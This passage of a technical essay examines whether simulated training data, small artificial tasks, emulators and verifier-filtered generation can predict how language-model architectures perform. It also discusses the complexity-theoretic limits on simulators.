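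The team's own results raise a more serious difficulty. When they fed the models single bytes of text instead of tokens of several letters, designs without attention overtook a strong Transformer. A single ranking from the exercises can't be right for both kinds of input. Ignoring the corpus therefore works only while the designs would rank in roughly the same order on all the corpora of interest.

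### From small exercises to eight billion parameters

The largest test of this approach concerns Canon layers, a small addition to existing architectures. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which the network's layers update. A Canon layer adds to each token's list a weighted sum of that list and the lists of the three tokens before it. Allen-Zhu (2025) developed these layers in Part 4.1 of the *Physics of Language Models* series, using five artificial tasks and networks small enough to train with little compute.

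One of the tasks measures how many steps of reasoning a network can do without writing them down. Given a shuffled list of links, such as d to b, c to a and a to d, the network must name the symbol three links after c, which is b. The other tasks require a network to trace many dependencies at once, store facts from invented biographies, do arithmetic with remembered tables, and follow the nested structure of an invented grammar. Adding Canon layers to a Transformer at least doubled its reasoning depth and increased its breadth by about 30%.

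Allen-Zhu found that training medium-sized models on real text, the obvious alternative, has errors of its own. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a common size for university research, changing the random start or the order of the data can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points, while designs often differ by around 2 points. A comparison on real data can therefore also get the sign of the difference wrong. No model of that size could do two-step reasoning, so the runs could not show which design was better at it.

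Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.2, tested the predictions with 64 runs at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of filtered and partly rewritten web text. An 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000. The results can be set beside those of the small tasks:

| Finding on the small tasks | Result in the large runs |
|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | In all four settings, the worst run with them beat the best run without them on an average of 13 benchmarks |
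| With Canon layers, gated linear attention (a simple design with a fixed-size memory) matches the more elaborate Gated DeltaNet and beats Mamba2 | Held at every size, with improved versions of the first two designs |
| Transformers reason over more steps than designs with a fixed-size memory | Unclear, because hardly any model could reliably do two steps |

This is good evidence that small artificial tasks can predict the sign of a difference, and sometimes a ranking, at a scale where direct experiments are very expensive. The tasks did not predict the size of the difference. A doubling of reasoning depth on them corresponded to a gain of 0.8 to 1.5 points on the benchmark average, and nobody has a rule for converting one into the other. Only the large runs showed that Canon layers cut the training tokens needed for a given score on MMLU (a broad exam for language models) by about 30%, which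 is the most useful figure for a company. The Transformers with Canon layers also applied position encoding to only a quarter of the usual dimensions, so the gain reflects both changes together.

The same researcher designed the tasks, ran the large tests and judged the match. The code and results are public, but a test would be more convincing if someone else ran it on designs already ranked by the tasks.

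Allen-Zhu goes further and concludes that the small tasks are a better way to compare architectures, because even expensive runs on real text can miss differences that the tasks reveal. This is plausible for noisy benchmarks, but it makes predictions from the tasks hard to disprove. In the two-step test, a model reads the birth years of three people and is told that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. It then has to give the birth year of one of the second three. The best 8-billion-parameter Transformers got about 50%, against 33% for guessing, and mostly lost this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. Until larger models can do such tasks reliably, the predicted ranking for deep reasoning will remain unconfirmed.

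The large runs also show how much the ranking of architectures depends on the measure. With Canon layers, gated linear attention beat the Transformers on the benchmark average at every size. Yet every model with a fixed-size memory did worse than the Transformers of its size at finding a birth year somewhere in a 500-token text. Allen-Zhu also regards loss as a poor guide to ability, since Mamba often reaches a lower loss early on while remaining weak at reasoning. Poli and colleagues tried to predict loss on real text, so a simulator could predict that correctly and still be wrong about the abilities Allen-Zhu wants to compare.

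### Emulators that learn from past runs

Another kind of targeted prediction needs no model of the data distribution. An emulator learns from the records of earlier training runs and predicts the course of new ones. In an early example for language models, Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, predicted the loss on a chosen test example after every step of fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a task. If the network sees one training example, i, at each step, their formula is:

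new loss = Aᵢ × old loss + Bᵢ

Suppose two examples teach the same thing and both have A = 0.5 and B = 0. If the loss starts at 100, whichever comes first lowers it to 50, and the other lowers it to 25. The second example reduces the loss by only half as much because the network has already learned part of what it teaches. Earlier methods could not represent this because they gave each example a fixed effect.

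The emulator runs in milliseconds and had a 75% lower squared error than those methods. But it has to learn A and B for every training example, and separately for every test example. With n training examples this takes at least 2n recorded training steps, and the team used between 20n and 60n. An example that appears in no earlier run has no A or B, so the emulator can't make predictions about new data. Guu and colleagues argue that developers usually retrain a model many times anyway, so collecting the records takes little extra compute. They make an exception for the initial training of large language models, where a single run can take months and a prediction would save the most.

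Emulators can generalise to new designs if they work from a description of the network. In *NAS-Bench-x11 and the Power of Learning Curves*, Yan, White and colleagues (2021) built several for architecture search, in which a program looks for good designs. They compressed each recorded learning curve, typically a hundred or more numbers, into a few coefficients. In one collection of designs, six were enough, and keeping more only reproduced random noise. A model then learned to predict the coefficients from a network's layout, and a second model added realistic noise.

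The training set for such an emulator often contains more than 10,000 trained networks. One emulator covers 10¹⁸ possible image classifiers, of which earlier researchers had trained 60,000. No laboratory could train 10,000 large language models to predict the next one. The emulator is also limited to the dataset and training procedure of the recorded runs. It can predict how an untried arrangement of familiar layers would learn the same images, but it cannot represent a new type of layer.

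### Who decides what matters

The main objection to targeted fidelity is that nobody knows in advance which features of the data affect the answer. Researchers find out by training networks, which is the work that simulation was supposed to replace. Poli and colleagues took their exercises from earlier studies of how trained Transformers work, but they still had to train hundreds of language models to learn that the recall exercises were informative. The memorisation exercise showed no relation to loss on the Pile, probably because all the designs did about equally well on that exercise. Cagnetta and colleagues derive their choice of two statistics from theory, but the derivation assumes fast learning, which they had to test on trained networks.

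Experts also disagree about which tasks to include. Allen-Zhu excludes simple recall and copying because small, shallow networks can do them, but they make up four of the six exercises Poli and colleagues use. In the later large runs, finding a single fact in a short text separated Transformers from their rivals more clearly than the standard benchmarks did. A researcher relying on judgment alone could reasonably have left that task out.

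The best answer to this objection is that the laboratory pays for the preparation once and can use what it learns in many experiments. Suppose it costs S to find out what matters, r to compare two designs with real runs, and s to compare them by simulation. The simulator then pays for itself after S/(r − s) comparisons. If the preparation takes 16 large runs at $100,000 each, and a small run costs a hundredth as much, the cautious end of Allen-Zhu's range, a real comparison costs $200,000 and a simulated one $2,000, so the preparation pays for itself by the ninth comparison. A laboratory that tests hundreds of ideas a year would come out far ahead even if the preparation cost ten times as much. Dozens of papers on architecture search have already reused the same few collections of trained networks in this way.

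This refutes the claim that targeted simulation can never save anything, but the saving lasts only while new questions resemble the old ones. The 16 runs showed that the simulator's errors were similar for the designs tested. A laboratory could reasonably expect the same for a minor variation on one of those designs. For a design that works differently, or a corpus for which different skills matter, the errors may no longer cancel, and the laboratory could not tell this from the simulator's output. It would have to keep checking some of the predictions with real runs, especially for its most unusual ideas.

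## Fourth reply: a weak generator corrected by a verifier

People can often recognise a good example that they could not have produced, and so can many computer programs. A researcher with a poor generator could therefore produce a very large number of examples and keep only the good ones. On this reply, premise 5 is false because the generator does not have to contain all the relevant knowledge; a verifier could supply whatever it lacks.

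*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the knapsack problem to show how much harder it can be to generate an answer than to check one. Given a list of numbers, the problem is to choose some that add up to a given total. Anyone can check an answer with a little addition, but no known method finds one quickly for every list. A generator that picks numbers at random, combined with a verifier that adds them up, will eventually find an answer if there is one, but with 50 numbers it may need around 10¹⁵ tries.

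In a newsletter post, Blalock uses filtering to explain why models often improve when trained on text that other models wrote, even though the data processing inequality seems to rule this out. Sometimes the model that wrote the text was better than the one trained on it. His more general explanation is that a filter can improve the generated data, depending on how much of the target distribution the generator covers. If the generator never produces anything like the target data, no filter will help. If it covers only part of the target, a filter can recover only that part. But if it gives every target example a reasonable probability, a good enough filter can turn its output into unlimited data from roughly the right distribution. Blalock also predicts that a bad enough generator will be inefficient however good the filter is, because good examples will be too rare. This problem is severe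 for long documents.

### Rejection sampling in the world of three words

The classic way to correct a generator is rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. Let p(x) be the real probability of an example and g(x) the probability that the generator gives it. Their quotient, p(x)/g(x), is the density ratio, and M is the largest density ratio of any example. The procedure has three steps:

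1. Draw an example x from the generator.
2. Calculate p(x)/(M g(x)), which is always between 0 and 1.
3. Keep x with that probability. Otherwise discard it and draw again.

The chance of drawing x and keeping it is g(x) × p(x)/(M g(x)) = p(x)/M, so the kept examples occur in exactly the real proportions. Summing p(x)/M over all examples gives 1/M, so the researcher needs M tries on average for each accepted example.

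Model A from the three-word world swapped the probabilities of rain and sun. Its largest density ratio is 2, for rain. In 400 words of its output, the filter would on average do the following:

| Word | Number generated | Density ratio | Chance of keeping it | Number kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 100 | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| sun | 200 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 50 |
| snow | 100 | 1 | 1/2 | 50 |

Half of the remaining words are rain, a quarter are sun and a quarter are snow, as in the real source. Model B never produces snow, so no filter can repair its output. *Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (2018), which applies the method to image generators, has to assume that the generator can produce everything that occurs in the real data.

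### The cost of correcting a whole document

The KL divergence from the generator to the real source is the average of log(p(x)/g(x)) over real examples, and log M is the maximum of the same quantity. A maximum can't be smaller than an average, so M is at least e raised to the KL divergence in nats.

Suppose the generator's excess loss is 0.05 nats per token, half the gap in the earlier example of two language models. Over a document of 1,000 tokens this adds up to 50 nats, so each accepted document takes at least e⁵⁰ tries, or about 5 × 10²¹. With a generator of one billion parameters, producing one accepted document would take about 10³⁴ operations, a billion times the training compute of Llama 3 70B. The actual number of tries could be higher than this lower bound. For Model A, the bound is 1.19 tries and the actual number is 2.

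Settling for approximately the right distribution doesn't avoid the problem. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, asked how many samples are needed to select one whose distribution is within ε of the target in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If only the KL divergence is known, roughly e^(KL/ε) samples are enough, and for some pairs of distributions no method of selection can do much better. Their modified filter caps M and leaves out examples whose density ratio is higher. These are the documents that the generator underproduces most, so the filtered data lacks the patterns that the generator was worst at.

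A researcher could also keep every document and weight it by its density ratio, which is called importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that accurate estimates then require about e^KL samples, which is again e⁵⁰ for the document above. As *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out, their full theorem is more precise, and the sharpness of the threshold depends on how much the log of the density ratio varies. If it typically varied by 10 nats between documents, the required number of samples might be 20,000 times smaller, but still far too large.

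Correcting a few coarse features takes far fewer samples. Suppose 30% of real documents contain dialogue but only 20% of generated ones do. The density ratio for this feature is 1.5 for documents with dialogue and 0.875 for the rest, so M is 1.5 and the researcher discards only a third of the output. Ten independent features with errors of this size would require 58 tries per document, and a hundred would require 4 × 10¹⁷. The method therefore works only for a short list of features, and the result is a partial simulator.

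### Checking the text while the generator writes it

Much of this computation is needed only because documents aren't checked until they are finished. Botta and colleagues consider a generator that writes random strings of 0s and 1s, one digit per call, when the only acceptable string is all 0s. For a string of 20 digits, checking only finished strings takes about 21 million calls on average. If a verifier can check after each digit whether the string could still become all 0s, the average is 40 calls.

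However, this kind of checking can produce the wrong proportions, even with a perfect verifier. Suppose the generator writes three random binary digits and the only forbidden string is 111. The other seven strings should be equally common. A verifier that checks each digit allows 1 and then 11, since 110 is still possible, and rejects only a final 1, which turns 111 into 110. So 110 occurs a quarter of the time and each of the other six strings an eighth of the time. Botta and colleagues remark that one acceptable string is enough for many uses, such as writing a proof. But a simulator of training data also has to get the proportions right.

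Speculative decoding speeds up text generation from a large language model by having a small draft model propose tokens, which the large model is then used to accept or reject. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the procedure accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p exceeds q, with probability proportional to p − q. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) both prove that the output has exactly the large model's distribution. A poor draft model makes the procedure slower but no less accurate. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026), which studies how to speed up training with speculative decoding, notes that the share of accepted tokens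 is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two models.

Verification can even repair Model B. If a model with the real probabilities checked Model B's words, it would accept three-quarters of them and replace half of the suns with snow. But the snow would come from the checking model, which must have the real probability of every word in every context. A researcher who had such a model could use it as the generator.

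### Correct code and typical code

Proof checkers and unit tests (short programs that test whether other code works) verify correctness. They are reliable, take little compute, and contain knowledge that the generator may lack. A simulator of training data needs a verifier of typicality, which checks whether examples occur as often in the simulated data as in the real corpus. The two kinds of verifier can give different results because real data contain many mistakes.

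Suppose 80% of the programs in a real corpus work, but only 30% of a generator's programs do. If the researcher discards every program that fails its tests, all the remaining programs work. The share of working programs is then 20 points too high instead of 50 points too low, which is closer to the real share, but a learner can no longer find out what broken programs look like or how often to expect them, as it would from real code. As a prediction of whether a real program works, the generator's original proportions have an excess loss of 0.53 nats, while the filtered proportions have an infinite loss, like Model B, because they give broken programs zero probability.

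The researcher can easily correct the proportion by keeping every working program and about 11% of the broken ones. This brings the share of working programs to 80% and takes 2.7 tries per accepted program. It requires one extra measurement from real code. But the broken programs would still contain the weak language model's mistakes, which probably differ from those of a tired programmer. The working programs may also differ from human ones in style, length and purpose, which unit tests don't measure.

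### A verifier of typicality

A distinguisher can verify typicality. If it is trained on equal numbers of real and generated examples and gives the correct probability D that an example is real, the ratio of real to generated density is D/(1 − D). An example with an 80% chance of being real is therefore four times as common in the real data as in the generator's output. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) uses this formula to correct image generators.

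A perfect verifier provides the density ratio that rejection sampling needs. Multiplying the generator's probability for an example by this ratio gives the example's real probability, which is what a perfect predictor needs. So the generator and the verifier together contain the complete knowledge of the data that premise 4 is about. Premise 5 is false as stated, because the generator doesn't have to contain all of this knowledge. But the objection still works with the weaker premise that the knowledge has to be somewhere in the simulator, and a verifier of typicality doesn't refute that.

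Dividing the knowledge between two networks may still make it easier to acquire. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, trained a language model of 203 million parameters on news articles, then trained a verifier of the same size to tell real 40-token continuations from generated ones. The language model alone had a perplexity of 14.9 on unseen articles. A single language model with twice as many parameters reached 13.9, while the combination of generator and verifier reached an estimated 12.4. The verifier has an advantage because it can read a whole passage in both directions, whereas the language model must predict each word without seeing the ones after it. This result is evidence that judging text can take less capacity than predicting it. However, the verifier was as large as the generator and learned from the same articles, so using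 it did not avoid the work of training on real text.

The experiment also shows how much sampling such a correction requires. The fall in perplexity from 14.9 to 12.4 is a gain of 0.18 nats per token, or 7.3 nats over 40 tokens, so exact rejection sampling would take at least 1,500 tries per continuation. Deng and colleagues drew 10,000 candidates per continuation and picked among them according to the verifier's scores. For a 1,000-token document with the same gain per token, the minimum would be about 10⁷⁹ tries.

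Deng and colleagues warn that the search would be "catastrophically inefficient" with a poor language model. The verifier would also learn less, because it could identify generated text by its crudest mistakes without learning anything subtle about real text. The reply is therefore least useful for weak generators, the case it was meant to address.

### What counts as an outside signal

Li and colleagues allow for an outside signal and use it to define a criterion for useful artificial data. They call a process "information-open" if the signal S carries information about the source X that the data D do not, or formally, if I(X; S | D) > 0.

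Li and colleagues sort published work into three groups. In the first, models train mostly on their own output without an outside check and gradually lose rare patterns. In the second, which has the most striking successes, a program checks the output, as in systems that write formal proofs, solve olympiad geometry problems or generate code and run it. The third group covers tasks without a clear right answer, where progress depends on a reference that stays fixed while the model changes, such as a teacher model or a written set of principles. The criterion fits all three groups, but Li and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate it, and they acknowledge that their theory is mostly qualitative. The theory doesn't predict how much data a given method would need.

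The criterion is too weak for a simulator. Any signal with some new information about X meets it, and in most of Li and colleagues' examples X is what makes an answer correct. A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" carries at most one bit. If a programming problem has 1,000 correct solutions, the verdict leaves up to 10 bits of uncertainty about which of them a person would write. Predicting what a learner would absorb from real code requires knowing how common each solution is. Li and colleagues regard ignoring differences between equally good answers as an advantage, because the model doesn't waste effort on them. They think this is why a judge trained only on whether mathematical answers were correct also became better at judging code and logic.

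A verifier can learn a different signal from the one its builders intended. Li and colleagues trained a judge of mathematical solutions on correct solutions from Google's Gemini and incorrect ones from Xiaomi's MiMo models. Gemini's solutions were longer and had a recognisable style, and the judge learned to recognise those features. Its training score kept rising after its accuracy on a balanced test had stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics. Mixing the sources fixed the problem, but the team had to notice it first. A distinguisher trained to recognise real text could make the same mistake, and a simulator built on it would then match the real corpus in little more than style.

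### Better models and wrong forecasts

Most experiments with verified data aim to produce a better model, but a forecaster wants to know how good a model would be after training on the real data, so a result that is too good is also an error. The difference is clearest in two studies that tested verifiers of varying quality.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, considered real inputs with generated labels, a fraction w of which are wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. For simple classifiers with unlimited data, they prove that the learner becomes perfectly accurate if

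w < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and gets everything wrong if w is above this limit. The condition just means that correct labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. If the verifier keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, the limit is 75%. A generator that is wrong 70% of the time would then be good enough for a perfect learner, even though about 44% of the labels that pass the filter would be wrong.

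With limited data, those wrong labels do matter. Feng and colleagues simulated learning curves for verifiers of different quality. With a perfect verifier, the curves matched those for real labels in every setting, but with a weaker one, the learner did best after about 10,000 examples and got worse with more. A researcher who relied on that simulation would have concluded that collecting more data makes the learner worse.

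They then trained a transformer to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, using 200,000 solved examples. The model's top-ranked answer was accurate to within 1% for about 20% of matrices. When it generated 50 answers per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60% of matrices, so it often produced good answers without ranking them first. A new model trained on 10 million unverified answers did worse than the original, while training on answers that had passed a perfect check nearly doubled the accuracy. This is the reply's most successful case, but the perfect check compared each answer with the true eigenvalues, and a program that can calculate those could have supplied the training data by itself.

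In the last experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries. They had it summarise all the articles, then kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human ones. A model trained on this selection scored higher than one trained on all the human summaries. That is an excellent result for anyone who needs a summariser, but it is a wrong forecast of what the model would learn from the human summaries. The selection had also already used every human summary. The team also tried Llama 3 as the verifier. It wrote better summaries than the generator, but its selection was hardly better than a random one, so a model that is good at a task may not be good at judging another model's attempts at it.

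*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that repeatedly trains on its own filtered output. In the paper's theory, the model fits a line to data and generates new points from it. A verifier keeps the points that lie close enough to its own line, and the model fits a new line to those. One round can bring the model closer to the truth, because the filter removes some of the random error from the small original sample. Over many rounds with growing samples, the model converges to the verifier's line, even if that line is wrong, so the simulator ends up with the verifier's errors in place of the generator's. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the line the model converges to.

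Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits from MNIST, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its output that a verifier rated most realistic. Its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, fell to 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images. However, the verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 images. With verifiers trained on fewer, the improvement stopped early or reversed. Keeping the top tenth also differs from rejection sampling because it favours the digits that are easiest to draw convincingly. They partly attribute the remaining gap to this bias.

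### When the filter is part of the real data source

A correctness filter causes no distortion if the planned training run will use the same filter. Laboratories already train models on generated solutions that have passed a test, a method that Li and colleagues call rejection-sampling fine-tuning. If a fixed model will write the solutions, that model and the test are the source of the data, and a researcher can sample from them without imitating human writers. The simulation leaves out broken programs because the actual training set will leave them out too.

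In many of these methods, however, the learner generates its own solutions, so the data change as it improves. Examples from late in training are then as hard to simulate as AlphaZero's games from the same stage.

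## How complex a simulator must be to pass as the real thing

So far, each verifier has been one particular program, and simulated data that pass one program's test may fail another's. Because it is hard to know in advance which patterns a learner will pick up, a cautious researcher would want data that pass every test up to some level of difficulty. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a task requires, has results on how large a simulator must be to produce such data. Training a network and measuring its loss is a test of the data, so if the simulator always had to be larger than the tests it passes, the circularity objection would nearly be a theorem.

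### Distinguishers as circuits

A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which turns one or two bits into a new bit. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. The circuit's size is the number of gates. Any program that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a circuit that isn't much larger, so size is a convenient measure of computation. A circuit can also contain stored information, such as the parameters of a trained network.

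Most of the theorems concern labels. An input x is a string of bits, such as an email. Its real label is 1 with probability g(x), which for an email could be the probability that the recipient marks it as spam. The simulator receives real inputs and gives each the label 1 with probability h(x). A distinguisher receives an input with one label and has to tell whether the label is real. The simulator fools the distinguisher if the distinguisher's advantage is at most ε.

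Because the inputs come first, the simulator can't choose a label and then write an input to fit it, the way the mystery author chooses the murderer and then writes the clues. These theorems therefore don't cover the cases where generating data is easiest.

### Guess, test and correct

*Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) proved what computer scientists now call the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. For any real labelling g, size s and ε, there is a simulator of size at most a constant times s/ε² that fools every distinguisher of size s or less to within ε.

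This limit does not depend on how complex g is. Suppose someone labelled each of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits by flipping a coin and kept the results. A table of the labels would have about 10³⁰ entries. But a simulator could simply give every string the label 1 half the time. It would get half the labels wrong, but no circuit of reasonable size could distinguish its labels from the real ones or identify the wrong ones.

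A simple version of the construction has three steps:

1. Set h(x) to 1/2 for every input.
2. Look for a distinguisher of size s or less with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop.
3. Otherwise, raise h by ε on the inputs for which this distinguisher accepts only the label 1, and lower it by ε on those for which it accepts only the label 0. Keep h between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose half of all emails are long, recipients mark 80% of long emails and 20% of short ones as spam, and ε is 0.1. The first simulator marks half the emails in each group as spam. A distinguisher that accepts "spam" for long emails and "not spam" for short ones accepts 80% of the real labels and 50% of the simulated ones. One correction changes the simulator's spam rates to 60% for long emails and 40% for short ones, and a second changes them to 70% and 30%. This reduces the distinguisher's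 advantage to 0.1, so the search moves on to other distinguishers.

The loop always ends. Let f(x) be 1 where step 3 raises h, −1 where it lowers h, and 0 elsewhere. The distinguisher's advantage is then E[f(g − h)], where E is the average over inputs. Each correction lowers the average squared error, E[(g − h)²], by at least

2ε × E[f(g − h)] − ε² × E[f²] > 2ε² − ε² = ε²

The squared error is at most 1/4 at the start, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, or 25 if ε is 0.1.

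Every round compares the simulator with real labels, and the finished simulator contains all the distinguishers that told its earlier versions apart from the real labels. Building the simulator is therefore a form of learning from real data. The method is closely related to boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

The finished simulator is also a good predictor. Trevisan and colleagues prove that when each input has one correct label, a simulator's average error is at most about twice that of any circuit it fools. If some circuit of size s could predict 90% of the labels, the simulator's labels would be wrong at most slightly more than 20% of the time. This supports premise 4 for labels, because a simulator that fools good predictors can't be a very poor predictor itself.

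### Why the simulator seems to have to be larger

In the 2008 version of their paper, Trevisan and colleagues give two counterexamples to the idea that a simulator of fixed size could fool much larger distinguishers. One uses a hash function, which scrambles its input so that the output looks random. For any simulator size S, there is a hash function g that a circuit only moderately larger than S can compute exactly, but that no circuit of size S can predict more than 55% of the time. The larger circuit can serve as a distinguisher by checking whether each label equals g(x). All the real labels pass this test, but at most 55% of the simulated ones do.

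The other counterexample concerns whole examples. It uses an extractor, a program that outputs a nearly fair coin flip given a sample from any sufficiently varied source that a circuit of size S can generate. The real source consists of all the strings for which the extractor outputs 1, so real samples always produce a 1, while samples from any sufficiently varied simulator of size S produce a 1 only about half the time.

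Cryptographers have worked out more exactly how complex the simulator must be. They want to know whether a few bits that leak from a device help an attacker. The leak is harmless if the attacker could have simulated those bits. Cryptographers often need ε to be 2⁻⁴⁰ or smaller, and at 2⁻⁴⁰ an overhead that grows with 1/ε⁴ is 2⁸⁰ times larger than one that grows with 1/ε². Skorski (2015), in *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited*, found a mistake in an earlier proof that the overhead grows only with 1/ε², and gave a new construction that does achieve this rate.

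In *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, Chen, Chung and Liao (2018) built a simulator for labels of ℓ bits that is about 2^ℓ/ε² times as complex as the distinguishers. They also proved a lower bound that matches this up to logarithmic factors, so such constructions cannot be much simpler. For a yes-or-no label, a simulator covered by the lower bound must make on the order of 1/ε² calls to distinguishers. For a token from a vocabulary of 65,535, ℓ is 16 and the bound is tens of thousands of times higher.

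The lower bound applies only to black-box simulators, which can run the distinguishers and use their outputs but can't exploit how they work. It also assumes a restriction that Chen and colleagues call mild. The bound doesn't cover simulators that aren't made up of distinguishers, such as the eight-bit rule behind a cellular automaton.

### Simulators that fool larger distinguishers

The 2008 counterexamples each fix the simulator's size first and then use a target just beyond its reach. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) instead starts with the target and lets the simulator's size depend on it. The paper shows that, with ε at 0.1, every target has a simulator of some size s that fools all distinguishers of size up to s¹⁰⁰. A 2021 paper on algorithmic fairness, which Dwork co-authored, already implied this, but nobody had explored what it meant for complexity theory.

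The proof uses the same loop, but the distinguishers grow along with the simulator. At each stage, either the simulator fools distinguishers much larger than itself, or one of them provides a correction. Each correction lowers the squared error by at least three-quarters of ε² (the missing quarter allows for rounding). The error can't fall below zero, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 if ε is 0.1. The simulator must therefore fool the much larger distinguishers at some stage.

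For inputs of n bits, Dwork and Tankala guarantee only that the size s lies between n and n^(10³⁰⁰). If n is 1,000, even one correction can bring the simulator to 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, gates.

Weakening the requirement reduces the worst-case size only a little. If the simulator has to fool distinguishers only twice its own size, their general theorem allows each correction to roughly triple its size, so 33 corrections could multiply it by 3³³, or about 6 × 10¹⁵. If ε is 0.01, there could be 3,333 corrections, and the multiplier would have about 1,600 digits. These are worst cases, and a much smaller simulator may be enough. For the coin-flip labels, the first guess needs no corrections.

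A supersimulator can be smaller than its distinguishers without being a worse predictor. Let f be any predictor small enough for a distinguisher to run both f and h and subtract one output from the other. Then:

E[(g − f)²] = E[(g − h)²] + 2E[(g − h)(h − f)] + E[(h − f)²] ≥ E[(g − h)²] − 2ε

The middle term is at least −2ε because the simulator fools the distinguisher based on h − f, and the last term can't be negative. So the simulator's squared error is at most 2ε higher than that of f. The simulator must therefore predict nearly as well as its observers can, although it can be smaller than they are.

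A researcher also can't determine from the theorem which size will work. To confirm that a simulator fools distinguishers twice its size, the researcher has to search for the best such distinguisher using real labels, which requires training a distinguisher larger than the simulator.

Dwork and Tankala note a similar result for neural networks, whose predictions are reliable in a strong sense at all but a limited number of "unlucky" network sizes. Both results hold because accuracy can't make many large jumps as size increases. This suggests that the slow improvement of language models helps simulation. If a model three times as large would barely lower the error, a distinguisher twice the size of the present model can have only a small advantage on any one label. This per-label limit doesn't settle how large the advantage can become over a whole training set.

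### A training run as a distinguisher

We can treat a complete experiment as one large distinguisher. It trains a network on N independent examples, measures the test loss, and outputs 1 if the loss is below some threshold. A forecaster wants to know how much the probability of outputting 1 can change when simulated examples replace real ones.

Replacing the real examples one at a time with simulated ones gives a series of N + 1 training sets, from all real to all simulated, in which each set differs from the next in a single example. If one replacement changed the probability by more than ε, then the same training run, with some choice of the other N − 1 examples built in, would be a distinguisher with an advantage above ε on that one example. So if no distinguisher of this kind has an advantage above ε, each replacement changes the probability by at most ε, and all N together change it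 by at most Nε.

Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument. Skorski mentions the same factor-of-N loss for a cipher that produces a series of outputs. Dwork and Tankala use the argument for tests on labelled examples in *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025, revised April 2026), a longer paper that supersedes *Supersimulators*.

Suppose the training set has a million examples and the researcher will accept a change of 0.1 in the probability. Then ε must be 10⁻⁷, and 1/ε² is 10¹⁴. The regularity lemma works for any family of distinguishers, so the researcher can limit the family to this training run with different examples built in. A black-box simulator would still need about 10¹⁴ calls to label one example, and each call is a complete training run. Labelling the whole training set would take about 10²⁰ training runs.

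A theorem by Dwork and Tankala has the same dependence on the number of examples. For any question that a circuit of size s can answer from m examples, simulators of size on the order of m²s are enough. For a million examples, m² is 10¹².

Each round of the loop also needs roughly 10¹⁴ real examples, because the advantage to be detected is about 10⁻⁷ and random variation would hide it in a much smaller sample. That is enough data to run the million-example experiment a hundred million times without reusing an example.

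In this construction the simulator consists of training runs, which is about as circular as a simulation can be. However, an advantage below 10⁻⁷ is sufficient for an accurate forecast but far from necessary, because Nε is a bound for the worst case of how errors add up. Conspicuous errors come close to that case. If a simulator produces an impossible example once in ten million draws, a training set of a million has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, close to the limit of 10%.

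Small errors in common frequencies matter much less. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, and the simulator produces a 1 in 50.01% of cases instead of 50%. The error per example is 10⁻⁴, a thousand times larger than the condition allows, and Nε is 100, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. But in a million examples the error adds only 100 to the expected number of 1s, while chance typically moves that number by about 500, so even the best possible distinguisher would have an advantage of only about 0.08.

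### A limited stock of examples can pass

The regularity lemma also applies to simulators that generate whole examples, but the simulator's size then depends on how unevenly the real source spreads its probability. If each example takes n bits to write down and none has a probability above 1/2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, the size grows with a power of 2ᵏ. For text, this is too large to be practical. A document of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 65,535 takes about 16,000 bits. If a perfect predictor still needed 5 bits per token on average, k would be at least 11,000.

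The simulator must be this complex because the lemma requires the simulated source to be as varied as the real one. Trevisan and colleagues, crediting Elad Verbin, note that without this requirement a stored random sample of real examples is enough. The number of examples needed depends on the size of the distinguishers and on ε.

As a rough calculation, suppose the distinguishers are networks with a million 16-bit parameters, so there are at most 2^16,000,000 of them for a given architecture. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that a random sample's average is far from the true average. It implies that with about 550 million stored examples, almost certainly none of these networks has an advantage above 0.1. The number of stored examples needed does not depend on how many different examples the real source can produce.

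GANs have this weakness too. A generator could pass a discriminator of limited size while producing only a narrow range of images, so passing is poor evidence that the generator covers everything in the real source.

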